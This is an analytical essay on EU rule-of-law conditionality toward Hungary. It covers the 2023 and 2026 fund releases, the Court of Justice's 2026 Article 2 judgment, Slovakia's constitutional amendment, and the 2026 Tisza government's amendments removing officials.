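| 20 November 2026 | Commission gives preliminary approval to the recovery payment | Up to 10 billion, not yet paid |

The EU promises cohesion money in yearly instalments. Under the regulation, a country permanently loses a suspended instalment if the Council does not restore it within about two years. Hungary lost one instalment at the end of 2024 and another a year later. Each was worth slightly more than a billion euros, and together they account for the missing 2.1 billion. Csaky expected more than another billion to lapse at the end of 2026. The Council's decision came about eleven weeks before that deadline.

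Magyar's government had reported its remedies on 9 September, and the Commission proposed lifting the measures two weeks later, according to The Brussels Times' *EU considers restoring €4.2b funding as Hungary claims rule of law progress* (2026). The Council's decision also ended a ban on new EU funding commitments to the public interest trusts that run many Hungarian universities. Orbán's government had handed the universities to these trusts and put political allies on their boards. The ban had shut the universities out of the Erasmus+ exchange programme and the Horizon Europe research programme. Students can probably return to Erasmus+ in spring 2027, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026).

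Six of the universities had challenged the ban in court, but the EU's General Court dismissed their cases on 30 September, the Cyprus News Agency reported. Students and researchers had lost opportunities because of who sat on boards they had not chosen. Acting against institutions can harm people in this way even when the legal ground is sound.

Under the deal that Magyar and Ursula von der Leyen announced on 29 May, Hungary stood to regain 16.4 billion euros. This included the 4.2 billion, about 10 billion from the recovery fund, and 2.2 billion in cohesion money that depended on academic freedom. The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU funding hinges on rule-of-law pledges and reforms* (2026) reports that Hungary was to phase out the trusts in return, and that von der Leyen wanted further steps on the child protection law.

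### The disputed release of December 2023

The Commission made its largest concession to Orbán on 13 December 2023, the day before a summit that was to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine. Orbán had threatened to veto the talks. Hungary published its last judicial reform on the 13th and wrote to Brussels in the early afternoon. Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) reports that the Commission confirmed shortly after 17:30 that it was satisfied. Hungary could then claim about 10.2 billion euros. The next day Orbán left the room while the other leaders agreed to open the talks.

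The European Parliament sued the Commission in March 2024 (case C-225/24), arguing that the Commission had misjudged Hungary's reforms, given no proper reasons and misused its powers. The Commission said it had acted "in full compliance with EU law" (De La Feld, 2024, *European Parliament will take the Eu Commission to court*). Daniel Freund, a German Green MEP who helped start the lawsuit, asked in *Hearing at the European Court of Justice begins* (2025) whether the Commission had used EU funds to buy Orbán's approval.

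Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the court on 12 February 2026 to annul the release. She considers that once the Commission has set its conditions, it may not pay until the state has met all of them and the necessary laws are in force and applied in practice. In her view, the Commission released the money before then, did not explain why, and did not properly examine the independence of the Kúria, appointments to the Constitutional Court, or the removal of obstacles to judges referring questions to the Court of Justice.

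But Ćapeta rejected the bribery charge for lack of evidence, as eucrim's *Spotlight AG* notes. The timing is suggestive, though Hungary also had every reason to finish its law before the summit, which could explain the coincidence. If the Commission was trying to buy off both of Orbán's vetoes, he dropped only one at the summit. He continued to block 50 billion euros of aid to Ukraine until February 2024.

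Ćapeta's opinion does not bind the judges, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. An annulment would leave the Commission to deal with money Hungary had largely spent. Orbán called repayment "absurd", according to Daily News Hungary's *Orbán calls repayment ‘absurd’ as EU court opinion questions EUR 10 billion*. Any repayment would now fall on the government that replaced his.

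### What Orbán's government changed

| What the EU wanted | What Orbán's government did |
|---|---|
| An independent anti-corruption body | Created the Integrity Authority in 2022, with limited powers |
| Judges' council able to check the head of court administration | Passed in May 2023 |
| No appeals by public authorities to the Constitutional Court against final judgments | Passed in May 2023 |
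| Judges free to put questions to the Court of Justice | Passed in 2023, the last part on the day of the release |
| No political conflicts of interest in the university trusts | Ministers left the boards; the Commission found a later bill inadequate |
| Membership of the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against EU funds | Refused, though membership was voluntary |
| Changes to the child protection law | Refused |
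| Compliance with EU asylum rulings | Refused, despite a court fine of a million euros a day |

Csaky estimated that roughly ten of the 27 super milestones were unmet or only partly complete in April 2026, which means Hungary had met about 17. The judicial reforms were real improvements. The Venice Commission had been asking for a stronger judges' council since 2012, but Hungary created one only when EU money depended on it. This timing suggests that withholding money changed Hungary's conduct more than advisory opinions had on their own.

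The reforms slightly loosened Orbán's control of the courts but left the same people in charge. The president of the Kúria, whom Fidesz's majority had elected in 2020, kept his post. No EU condition required Hungary to change the electoral system or reduce the number of cardinal laws. On 12 December 2023, the day before the release, parliament gave Orbán a new way to put pressure on his critics by creating the Sovereignty Protection Office, which could investigate organisations and journalists suspected of serving foreign interests.

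McCourt (2026) judges in *How To Restore the Dismantled Rule of Law In Hungary* that the EU failed to bring about any real change but may have stalled worse attacks. The judgment that nothing really changed is too harsh on the judicial reforms. It is plausible that the EU stalled worse attacks, but this is hard to test because it concerns laws that Fidesz never passed.

### When losing money is enough to deter a government

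A simple condition helps explain this mixture of compliance and refusal. A government that weighs costs and benefits will give way when

*p* × *L* > *V*

where *p* is the probability that it will lose the money for good, *L* is the sum at stake, and *V* is the value to the ruling party of keeping the power it would put at risk by complying.

*L* is the 18 billion euros that were still blocked in 2026. When Orbán fell, Hungary had permanently lost about a third of the 6.3 billion frozen under the regulation. If his government expected to lose a third of the 18 billion, its expected loss was 6 billion. Csaky equates 34 billion euros with about 14 percent of Hungary's GDP, which implies a GDP of around 243 billion. The expected loss would therefore be about 2.5 percent of one year's GDP.

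*V* has no market price, but the state budget gives some sense of its scale. IntelliNews' *Hungary reaches historic political deal with EC on unlocking €16.4bn* (2026) puts the 16.4 billion euros in Magyar's deal at about 13 percent of Hungary's annual budget. That implies an annual budget of about 126 billion euros, so a party that stays in office for four years directs roughly 505 billion.

The threat of losing EU money would have worked only if Fidesz valued that control at less than 1.2 percent of the spending. If Fidesz valued it at 2 percent, or about 10 billion euros, the probability of permanent loss would have had to exceed 56 percent. If it valued staying in power at more than 18 billion euros, even the certain loss of all the money would not have been enough.

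These figures probably overstate the pressure on Fidesz, because the loss fell on the whole country, while the party held the power. The government could also replace part of the money by borrowing, as it did in 2024 with a billion euros from Chinese banks. But the calculation leaves out the freeze's effect on voters. If the freeze raised the chance of losing the next election by 20 percentage points, it would add 2 billion euros to the expected cost when *V* is 10 billion. The total would then be 8 billion, which is still too little to outweigh *V*.

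Orbán could, however, decide on each reform separately. The judicial reforms of 2023 were worth 10.2 billion euros, payment was likely, and he gave up little political power because his appointees stayed. Giving up the trusts would have brought in 2.2 billion euros but ended his allies' control of universities and their assets. The same condition, applied to each reform, correctly predicts that he would accept the first bargain and resist the second.

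None of this shows whether a threat to withhold money could have prevented the capture. The regulation did not exist in 2011, so Fidesz had no reason to fear this penalty when it wrote the Fundamental Law. A party planning the same thing today knows that the EU can freeze its country's funds, but also that Orbán's government recovered a large part of Hungary's while still in office, which lowers *p*.

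### How voters respond

Voters might punish a government for losing EU money, or they might rally behind it against outsiders. Schlipphak and Treib (2017), in *Playing the Blame Game on Brussels*, warned of the second reaction, arguing that a government can present outside pressure as an attack on the whole nation and come out stronger. They examined Hungary and Austria, whose government the other 14 member states isolated diplomatically in 2000 after a far-right party joined it. But the argument rests on these two cases and predates the freezing of funds under the regulation.

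Survey experiments give some reason to doubt that a decision provokes a backlash just because it comes from abroad. *Sovereignty, Substance, and Public Support for European Courts' Human Rights Rulings* (Madsen, Mayoral, Strezhnev and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in Denmark, France, Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom. Participants read about an extradition, a fine for burning Qurans and an eviction. The experiments varied whether a European court disagreed with the national court and whether the person bringing the case won. Disagreement between the courts had little effect on whether people accepted the ruling, but who won mattered a great deal. The experiments tested reactions to court rulings rather than financial sanctions, and no Hungarians took part.

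In a survey of about 25,000 people for the European Parliament in autumn 2020, 77 percent agreed that EU funds should depend on a government's respect for the rule of law and democratic principles. People who support such a rule in general can still resent it when their own town loses a new railway.

Hungarian election results are a cruder test. Fidesz won 54 percent of the list vote in April 2022, eight months before the Council froze any funds. In the European election of June 2024, it won 45 percent to Tisza's 30. In April 2026, it fell to 38 percent against Tisza's 53, according to the preliminary count Csaky gives.

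The best evidence that the freeze contributed comes from Tisza's campaign. Its central economic promise was to unlock about 17 billion euros, at a time when Csaky describes weak growth and underfunded public services. Only a new government could credibly make that promise, because Orbán had already shown which conditions he would not meet. Csaky adds that in the last days of the campaign the vote increasingly looked like a referendum on EU membership, the opposite of what would be expected if the freeze had rallied voters against Brussels.

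Yet Hungarians had many other reasons to reject Fidesz. Inflation passed 25 percent in early 2023. A year later the president resigned over her pardon of a man who had helped cover up child abuse, and the scandal brought Magyar into politics. He then united an opposition that had been divided for over a decade. The freeze had been in place for more than a year before he appeared, and no serious rival to Orbán had emerged in that time. Even without the EU money, Orbán spent heavily before the vote to try to buy support.

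Poland's PiS, which was also short of EU money, fell from 44 percent of the vote in 2019 to 35 percent in 2023 and lost power. The Polish and Hungarian defeats fit the idea that frozen funds hurt governments, but both parties had also governed during the worst inflation in decades. A better test would compare the swing in places that relied heavily on EU money with the swing in similar places that did not. In Hungary, the freeze most likely gave a strong challenger a useful promise, but it is much less certain that it decided the election.

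### The quick release to Poland and the slower one to Hungary

Donald Tusk took office in Poland on 13 December 2023, the same day the Commission released Hungary's cohesion money. On 29 February 2024, nine days after Tusk's government presented its plan for the courts, the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to 137 billion euros in cohesion and recovery funds. The Commission set up no mechanism to monitor the plan or respond if progress stopped.

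Critics called the release premature and political. Maurice notes that von der Leyen had signalled before Poland voted that she intended to release funds. In the Commission's defence, withholding money from a reforming government could have helped PiS return to power.

Magyar had to show more than Tusk did before Hungary got its money. His government took office in May 2026, and the Council restored the first funds five months later, after Hungary amended more than 100 pieces of legislation by the government's count. He could move this fast because, unlike Tusk, he had a supermajority. Hungary also began joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office.

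The recovery fund allowed less time, because governments had to meet their milestones by 31 August and the final payments are due by the end of 2026. The Commission approved a revised plan in June, on the day of Magyar's first EU summit (Zsiros, 2026, *EU Commission approves Hungary's revised €10bn recovery plan*). The plan offered 6.5 billion euros in grants and 3.5 billion in loans. The old plan had 368 milestones and targets, by Maurice's count, but the payment request that followed covered only 127.

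The Commission found on 20 November that Hungary had met 126 of them. The exception was an interim report on the effectiveness of tax rules, and the Commission may reduce the payment for it. According to *EU Commission Gives Preliminary Green Light to Hungary’s EUR 10 bln Recovery* (Gaál, 2026), a committee of member states' officials then had four weeks to give its opinion before the Commission could decide on the payment. The payment deadline weakened the threat to wait for better evidence, since Hungary would lose any money not paid in time, whatever Magyar did next.

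After visiting Budapest, Freund (2026) wrote in *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden* that the reforms largely met the Commission's conditions, but that the Commission should have waited to see them work. He noted that the European prosecutors are unlikely to start investigating in Hungary before mid-2027, and that Hungary still had not carried out court rulings on asylum and LGBT rights. Wahl (2026) recounts in *Hungary: Rule-of-Law Developments January-August 2026* that John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele, citing Poland, had urged the EU in May to release money only for laws that were actually being applied.

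Their test closely resembles Ćapeta's. The Polish release would have failed it, since most of the planned laws did not exist. Hungary had enacted its laws, but a few months of practice cannot show how prosecutors will treat members of the new governing party. Maurice proposes releasing money in stages as a government carries out its reforms, which suits cohesion funds better than a recovery fund about to expire. Even so, the Council restored the whole 4.2 billion at once.

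### The charge that withholding money is a political weapon

Orbán's supporters say that Brussels withholds money to influence elections. The European Conservative's *EU Court Says Hungary Funds Were Unlawfully Released in 2023*, a partisan account, presents Ćapeta's opinion as part of a campaign to pressure Hungary shortly before it voted. The charge has some force because Poland and Hungary both regained their money soon after voters chose a party from von der Leyen's EPP.

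The EU can reply that the Court of Justice upheld the regulation and that ministers from many parties voted for the 2022 measures. Hungary knew the conditions years before the 2026 election and could have met them under Orbán. The Commission has also withheld part of a recovery payment from governments with which it had no dispute over democracy, starting with Lithuania in 2023 over tax reforms. The new governments in Warsaw and Budapest changed their policies as well as their party ties, so they would also have fared better than their predecessors if the conditions were applied fairly.

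This reply works better for the decisions to freeze money than for the decisions to release it. The Commission released 10.2 billion euros to Orbán's government in 2023, two years after Fidesz left the EPP, which is hard to explain as party favouritism. It looks more like bargaining over Ukraine, and Euronews (2026) reports that many MEPs suspected this. Orbán's defenders make much the same complaint as Hungary's critics. The European Conservative's *Luxembourg Court Weighs Battle Over Hungarian Funds* accuses the EU of applying political rather than legal criteria.

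Ćapeta's proposed rule would make such bargaining harder by requiring the Commission to show publicly how a government had met each condition. She argues that the Commission owes all EU citizens this explanation because the money is theirs. The Commission never published its December 2023 decision.

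## The 2026 judgment on the EU's founding values and its reach over constitutional amendments

The conditionality regulation applies only when a breach threatens the EU budget, and the ruling against Poland's Constitutional Tribunal relied on Poland having broken its own rules. The EU may be unable to use either ground against a party that captures a state by lawful amendment. On 21 April 2026, in *Commission v Hungary* (C-769/22), the Court of Justice held for the first time that a member state had breached the Article 2 values themselves. The case concerned a statute on LGBT content, but the reasoning could extend to constitutional amendments.

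The court ruled nine days after Viktor Orbán lost the election. He was still prime minister (Pollet 2026, *EU top court strikes down Hungary’s anti-LGBTQ+ rules*), but Péter Magyar took over the following month. It is therefore unknown whether the government that passed the law would have obeyed the ruling.

### The 2021 law and the findings against it

Hungary's parliament passed the law in June 2021. Its title referred to stricter measures against people convicted of paedophilia, but much of the text restricted content that portrays or promotes homosexuality, gender reassignment or an identity other than the sex assigned at birth. Broadcasters could show programmes centred on these subjects only between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. Similar restrictions covered advertising, sex education and any other material available to minors.

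The Commission sued in December 2022. Sixteen member states and the European Parliament intervened on its side, more support than any earlier infringement action had drawn, according to *Making Article 2 TEU Justiciable* (Río Santos, 2026). The judges sat as a full court, which they do only for exceptionally important cases, and upheld every complaint.

They began with the freedom to provide services across borders, which covers broadcasters, advertisers and online businesses. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Values of the European Union* (2026) explains that states may restrict services to protect children or respect parents' convictions, and that they have some freedom to decide what harms minors. But the Hungarian law treated any portrayal of these identities as harmful, whatever it showed. Koen Lenaerts, the Court's president, said in *Landmark Decisions of the Court of Justice*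 (2026), a lecture giving his personal views, that a cooking show in which a chef bakes a wedding cake for a same-sex couple is no more harmful than one with a cake for a man and a woman.

The judges found that the law discriminated so severely that it violated the "essence" of the ban on discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. No aim can justify a breach of a right's essence, so Hungary's child-protection defence failed. The law also violated the Charter's protection of private life and free expression. For the first time, the Court found a breach of human dignity, because the law treated a group of people as a threat to society and its title associated them with paedophiles.

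Hungary had also widened access to the criminal records of people convicted of sexual offences against children. The Court accepted that such access can be lawful, but held that Hungary had not defined precisely enough who could see the records and on what conditions. It found that this breached data protection law, but did not count it among the breaches of the Article 2 values. In SIEPS's *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU*, Lucia Serena Rossi, a former judge of the Court, suggests that the Court could have included it, because the breach was serious enough to affect individual freedom.

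### What counts as a breach of the values

A state breaches Article 2 itself only through "manifest and particularly serious breaches of one or more values". Violating several Charter rights at once may indicate such a breach but does not prove one. Río Santos identifies three features that together made the Hungarian law meet this threshold: lawmakers applied one discriminatory premise in four sectors, they had no scientific basis for it, and they put the slur in the title. He adds that nobody knows how many of these features a law could lack and still breach Article 2.

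Rossi proposes a more general test for a breach of Article 2, requiring violations that reduce existing protection, occur on a large scale and significantly affect society. A single act of discrimination could then violate the Charter without breaching Article 2. Her conditions fit the case, but the Court has not adopted them.

Hungary also relied on Article 4(2) of the EU treaty, which requires the Union to respect its members' national identities. The Commission had suggested weighing this claim against the harm the law did. The Court refused to weigh it, and held that Article 4(2) protects only a view of national identity consistent with the Article 2 values. This part of the ruling matters for amendments because a constitution is the obvious place for a government to declare what its national identity is.

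Before 2026 the Court had enforced the values only through more specific rules.

| Year | Case | How the Court used Article 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Pay of Portuguese judges | Enforced the rule of law through Article 19, the duty to keep courts independent |
| 2021 | *Repubblika*, on the appointment of judges in Malta | Held that a state may not reduce its protection of the values after joining |
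| 2022 | Hungary's and Poland's challenges to budget conditionality | Held that more specific principles turn the values into binding duties |
| 2026 | *Commission v Hungary* | Found a separate breach of Article 2 |

Those specific rules have limits, since Article 19 applies in the fields that EU law covers and the Charter binds a state only when it implements EU law. Article 2's wording has no such limit. Using Article 2 as a freestanding ground could therefore matter most for democracy, because EU law has detailed rules on broadcasting but almost none on how a country elects its own parliament. Verfassungsblog's *The Red Lines of European Society* (2026), by the legal scholars Armin von Bogdandy and Luke Dimitrios Spieker, argues that finding a breach of Article 2 could also support a decision under Article 7 or a freeze on EU funds.

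### Could the Court condemn a constitutional amendment?

The 2021 Hungarian law was a statute, so the judges did not have to decide whether their test applies to a constitutional amendment passed by the required majority. But in 2025 parliament used that law as the basis for its ban on Pride marches, and the Fifteenth Amendment gave the ban constitutional backing. De Groot concludes that the ban would also breach Article 2. If that is right, Hungary could hardly defend the ban by citing the Fundamental Law.

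The argument that the Court could condemn an amendment has four premises:

1. EU law binds the whole state, including those who amend its constitution.
2. The Court can enforce the Article 2 values.
3. The amendment is a manifest and particularly serious breach of them.
4. The amendment has a link to some other rule of EU law, or needs none.

**EU law binds the whole state.** The Court has long refused to exempt constitutional rules. In 2000 it held that Germany could not bar women from all armed military posts, and Germany amended its Basic Law that year. In *Michaniki* (2008) it ruled out an automatic ban on awarding public works contracts to owners of media companies, which Greece had added to its constitution in 2001. National constitutional courts object to EU supremacy without exceptions, as Nagy's *The Rebellion of Constitutional Courts* describes. If EU law applies in a country only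 because its constitution allows it, an amendment could withdraw part of that permission. But this objection affects whether a state will obey a ruling more than whether the Court will issue one. A captured constitutional court can give the government a legal excuse to disobey, as Poland's did.

**The Court can enforce the values.** Martijn van den Brink objects in Verfassungsblog's *A Constitutional Court without a Constitutional Compass* (2026) that the treaty already has a procedure for enforcing them, Article 7. The Court cited notes by the drafters of the failed European constitution, who wanted states to know which obligations could lead to sanctions. Van den Brink points out that the drafters had Article 7 in mind. His criticism of this evidence is fair, but von Bogdandy and Spieker have a better argument for the Court's conclusion. An earlier treaty excluded the predecessor of Article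 2 from the Court's jurisdiction, and the Treaty of Lisbon removed that exclusion. The question is now settled in practice unless the judges change their minds or the member states amend the treaty.

**The breach must be serious enough.** A government that won an election and met the amendment threshold can show that its amendment is valid under domestic law, but that does not answer a charge under EU law. Its argument that it copied each new rule from a respectable democracy is harder to dismiss. The judgment helps here because the judges assessed Hungary's changes to four statutes together, as a "coordinated series of discriminatory measures", and capture also works through combinations of rules. However, they found those measures serious because they stigmatised a minority, and they have not yet said what would count as a manifest and particularly serious breach of democracy.

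**A link to EU law exists or is not needed.** This premise is the least certain, because Hungary had broken several other EU rules and the Court did not have to decide whether Article 2 can be enforced on its own. Von Bogdandy and Spieker read the judgment as opening areas such as electoral law and the organisation of the state to review. The objection is that judges cannot give the EU new powers by citing a value, much as PiS argued over the Polish courts. In another 2026 case, between Orbán and the news site 24.hu, the Court held that citing Article 2 does not make the Charter apply to a dispute that EU law does not otherwise cover. Rossi finds it hard to imagine a case based on Article 2 without a more specific rule, except after something like a coup or the suspension of elections. Even then she would combine it with Article 49, which makes respect for the values a condition of joining.

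The Court may be able to avoid that question. Under Article 10 of the EU treaty, the governments in the Council are democratically accountable to their parliaments or citizens. An amendment that makes a government nearly impossible to vote out arguably breaks that rule. The Commission relied on Articles 2 and 10 in June 2023, when it opened a case against Poland over a new body to investigate politicians for Russian influence. That case never reached judgment, so the argument remains untested.

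Even if the Commission won such a case, the state would still need the votes to change its constitution. Suppose Party A's country belonged to the EU and the opposition took office with 60 seats after Party A had raised the amendment threshold to 80. The Court's judgment would require the new government to make an amendment it could not pass, and the government might face fines for its predecessor's breach. National judges can ignore a domestic rule that conflicts with EU law, but only if the EU rule is precise enough for them to apply directly. Article 19 is precise enough, but Rossi argues that Article 2 is not.

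### Slovakia's amendment on national identity

The argument can be tested on a real amendment from Slovakia. On 26 September 2025, the Slovak parliament passed it with 90 of 150 votes, exactly the three fifths required. Prime Minister Robert Fico's coalition had too few seats and relied on opposition members. In the new text, Slovakia claims to keep its sovereignty over national identity, especially over basic cultural and ethical questions. Reuters' *EU opens case against Slovakia over constitutional change* (2025) describes the effect as giving Slovak law precedence over EU law on such matters, including family and gender.

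The Commission had raised concerns before the vote. A week after the vote, a spokesman said that EU law also takes precedence over national constitutions, according to Agence Europe's *EU law takes precedence over national law, says European Commission* (2025). On 21 November the Commission sent Slovakia a letter of formal notice. According to Wahl's *Slovakia under the EU's Rule-of-Law Eye* (2025), the Commission objects that the amendment lets Slovak authorities and courts decide whether and how far EU law, including Court of Justice rulings, applies.

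Grajcarová reports in *EU Launches Infringement Procedure over Slovak Constitutional Amendment* that Fico replied that the EU treaty protects national identity and that the Commission's worries were hypothetical. The April judgment badly weakened the first defence. Lenaerts spoke at Slovakia's Constitutional Court three days after delivering it, and in a later lecture based largely on that speech he insists that national identity must align with the Article 2 values. The second defence is better, since a clause that no court has used against EU law has done little measurable harm. But the Court of Justice does not always require actual harm, and in the Hungarian case it counted some restrictions on online services that, on Rossi's reading, were only potential.

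The Commission does not appear to have taken the Slovak case past the formal notice by early December 2026. The two new cases it announced against Slovakia in November concerned the environment and transport, according to STVR's *EU Takes Legal Action against Slovakia over Two Violations*.

If the case reaches the judges, they could condemn the amendment for denying the primacy of EU law without finding a separate breach of Article 2. They would probably struggle to find one, because asserting an identity is much less serious than using it to strip people of their rights. A ruling against Slovakia would confirm that passing an amendment with the required majority does not protect it. It would show much less about amendments that entrench a ruling party without mentioning EU law.

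### An amendment that packs the constitutional court

Party A's first amendment is such a case. It retired three constitutional judges early, barred the court from reviewing amendments and let Party A fill nine of the fifteen seats.

The Court of Justice could examine this amendment under Article 19. Unlike PiS, Party A changed the rules before it filled the seats, so the Court would have no broken domestic rule to cite. But the early retirements are still open to challenge. In 2019 the Court ruled against Poland's removal of Supreme Court judges because judges need secure terms, and that principle applies whether a statute or an amendment removes them.

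The enlargement is easier to defend. EU law does not set the number of judges on a national court, and the Court of Justice never ruled on Hungary's enlargement of its Constitutional Court. The Commission would have to show that the new seats, the retirements and the bar on review formed one plan to end the national court's independence. The rule in *Repubblika* would help the Commission, because it lets the Court of Justice compare that independence before and after the amendment.

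Even a ruling limited to the retirements could undo the capture. If the three judges returned and three of Party A's appointees gave up their seats, the earlier judges would have a majority of nine to six. Party A could amend the constitution again and add four seats, giving it a majority of ten to nine, but the enlargement would then be much harder to pass off as reform. The outcome would depend on how quickly the court acted. An interim order could freeze the appointments, as the October 2018 order did in Warsaw. Without one, Party A could offer the judges compensation and keep its appointees, much as Hungary did after it lost the retirement case in 2012.

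The Commission would have a weaker case against Party A's electoral map. The map does not remove any judges, so the Commission would have to rely on the value of democracy itself, and both the seriousness of the breach and its link to EU law could be disputed.

### Will judges define the values without limit?

Critics fear that judges will read their own politics into words like "democracy" and "pluralism". The conservative European Centre for Law and Justice (ECLJ) makes this charge in *Is Wokism One of the European Fundamental Union's Values?*, accusing the Court of making itself the arbiter of national identities. Van den Brink accepts that constitutional courts make political choices, but objects that the Court presented its choice as the natural meaning of the treaty. He also objects that it took a large risk for little gain, since the Hungarian law already broke other EU rules.

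He also finds two incompatible tests in the judgment. The Court said that a state may not reduce its protection of the values, which requires comparing the new law with the old one. It then said that only manifest and particularly serious breaches count, which requires comparing the new law with a minimum standard. A country with unusually strong safeguards could weaken them and remain well above the minimum, failing the first test but passing the second.

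Von Bogdandy and Spieker reply that the high threshold lets the Court mark outer limits without designing national constitutions. They add that Hungary's government had agreed to the appointment of every judge. The second argument is weak, because agreeing to a judge's appointment does not mean accepting whatever the judge later decides. The first is better, but the judges set the threshold themselves and could lower it.

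Lena Kaiser defends the Court's power to hear such cases, but argues in Verfassungsblog's *Heavy Artillery, Light Reasoning* (2026) that the Court gave states no guidance on what makes a breach "manifest" or "particularly serious". It also ignored the different thresholds that the intervening governments had proposed. The judges applied their test to Hungary in four of the judgment's 621 paragraphs, which was enough for a law that few democracies would defend. An amendment that changes an electoral system will have respectable precedents and a large majority behind it, so the Court will need to explain in much more detail why such an amendment meets the test.

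## Hungary's second supermajority in 2026: telling repair from capture

On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament, eight more than it needed to amend the Fundamental Law without other parties' votes. Turnout was 79 percent, the highest since the end of communism. The electoral system, which Fidesz had redesigned, gave Tisza about 71 percent of the seats for 53 percent of the list vote, a slightly larger bonus than Fidesz had received in 2010.

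According to Wahl, Magyar promised the next day to restore checks and balances without anti-democratic methods. He also called on senior officials who owed their posts to Fidesz to resign. President Tamás Sulyok and others stayed, so Tisza changed the constitution to end their terms, as Fidesz had once done to remove officials. European bodies had objected to this technique for over a decade and now had to decide whether a government could use it to undo capture.

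### The amendments of June and July

Parliament passed the Sixteenth Amendment in June without public consultation. It limits prime ministers to eight years in office and counts years already served. Orbán has served 20, so he cannot in practice return to the post, as OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) points out. According to Daily News Hungary, the bill also abolished Orbán's Sovereignty Protection Office.

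The government presented the Seventeenth Amendment as a stopgap until Hungary has a new constitution. It made these main changes:

- It ended Sulyok's presidency the day after the amendment took effect.
- It restored a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which ended the terms of four of the 15, including the court's president.
- It barred anyone who has sat in parliament for 12 years from standing again.
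- It created a National Asset Recovery and Protection Office to recover and protect state property.
- It gave the Constitutional Court back its full power to review tax and budget laws, and let the judges elect their own president.
- It created a new way to remove the heads of the Kúria and of the court administration.
- It cut the number of subjects that require a two-thirds law.

The bill also abolished the Fiscal Council's veto over the budget, according to IntelliNews' *Hungarian government's planned constitutional change paves way to remove president* (2026).

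| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 May | Sulyok puts questions to the Venice Commission |
| 22 June | Government publishes the draft Seventeenth Amendment |
| 27 June | Public comments close |
| 2 July | Venice Commission delegation visits Budapest |
| 4 July | Government submits the amendment to parliament |
| 13 July | Parliament adopts it |
| 11 August | Parliament elects a new president |
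| 1 September | The four judges' terms end |
| 11–12 December | Venice Commission due to consider its opinion |

Tisza took 21 days to move the Seventeenth Amendment from publication to adoption, nine of them in parliament. Fidesz had taken five weeks over the entire Fundamental Law. The public had five days to comment on the amendment, although Hungarian law requires at least eight for an ordinary bill. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) argues that this minimum also applies to constitutional amendments.

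The new president is András Baka, whom Fidesz had removed from the Supreme Court through a clause in the constitution. Tisza removed his predecessor as president in the same way. Baka received 140 votes, while Fidesz and its Christian Democrat ally boycotted the election.

### Sulyok's two appeals

Fidesz's majority had elected Sulyok president in 2024. Under the Fundamental Law, parliament can start impeachment by a two-thirds vote, but only the Constitutional Court can remove a president, and only for an intentional breach of the law or an intentional crime. The government did not try to prove either.

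In *Question (and sub-questions) addressed to the European Commission for Democracy through Law* (2026), Sulyok asked the Venice Commission whether a president elected by parliament can lose office for political reasons. He argued that terms longer than a parliament's spread power over time, and that this matters most when one party holds two thirds of the seats. A Hungarian president can send a new law to the Constitutional Court before it takes effect, but might be afraid to do so if an unpopular decision could lead to removal from office.

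He also pointed out that the rules for electing and removing presidents had hardly changed since 1990, and that neither the Venice Commission nor the European Commission had found fault with them. This is his best argument, because Polish judges nominated after 2018 owed their posts to a council that European courts had found defective, while nobody had shown a comparable defect in Sulyok's election. The case against him therefore had to rest on his conduct.

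In June, Sulyok asked the Constitutional Court whether parliament could use amendments to end officials' terms. Seven judges asked to withdraw because of a conflict of interest, and the court's president took the case off the agenda. Even if the court had heard the case, it was unlikely to protect him, because Fidesz's Fourth Amendment had barred it from reviewing the content of amendments.

The Venice Commission was at first more accommodating. On 4 June Sulyok announced that the Commission would use its urgent procedure, according to Klubrádió's *A Velencei Bizottság sürgős eljárásban vizsgálja Sulyok elmozdításának ügyét*. Barta (2026) reports in *A Velencei Bizottság magyar tagja még az ülésteremben sem lehet ott* that Hungary's member could not be in the room for the discussion. This was a sensible precaution, because the member, László Trócsányi, had been Orbán's justice minister, and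 his listed substitute, András Zs. Varga, was the Kúria president, whom Tisza also wanted to replace.

Magyar invited a delegation, and the Venice Commission's president, Marta Cartabia, came to Budapest on 2 July with its Austrian member and its secretary. They met Sulyok, Magyar and several ministers, and discussed the timing of the amendment (Venice Commission 2026). The government submitted the bill two days later, so if Cartabia asked for a delay, she did not get one.

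Magyar said that the delegation had voiced no criticism of the plan to remove Sulyok, according to Telex's *Venice Commission delegation voiced no criticism of constitutional amendment to remove President* (2026). This is weak evidence of the Commission's view, since a delegation cannot speak for the Commission before the plenary session has met. Magyar was using the visit much as Orbán's government had used the Commission's "warm welcome" in 2013.

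On 13 July, the day parliament voted, Sulyok's office announced that the Commission had switched to its ordinary procedure and would take up the case in October, as Népszava's *A Velencei Bizottság a korábban jelzett sürgős helyett csak rendes eljárási menetben* (2026) reports. The government then added questions about how to make a new constitution, and the Commission moved the opinion to its December session, according to Sereg. Another delegation came to Budapest on 29 October and met Fidesz members.

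By early December the Commission had not adopted the opinion. Even if adopted on schedule, it will come more than six months after Sulyok's request and five months after the vote, with his successor already in office. The questions about the new constitution may prove more useful because the Commission can still influence the text, which the government plans to spend a year or more drafting before it holds a referendum.

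### Why defenders accept an exceptional removal

Under the ordinary procedure, the decision to remove Sulyok belonged to a court that Fidesz had filled. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee thinks nobody could have relied on that court to decide objectively, and notes that it would have faced no deadline. Seven judges withdrew from Sulyok's own case, which supports the doubt about objectivity. If a party can capture both an office and the body that decides whether to remove its holder, a rule that allows removal only through the regular procedure protects the party's control of the office.

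In Poland, where reformers left such officials in place, presidents aligned with PiS blocked Tusk's court bills for more than two years. Hungary's parliament, unlike Poland's, can override a president's political veto by a simple majority. But President Sulyok could still send reforms to a Constitutional Court that might strike them down.

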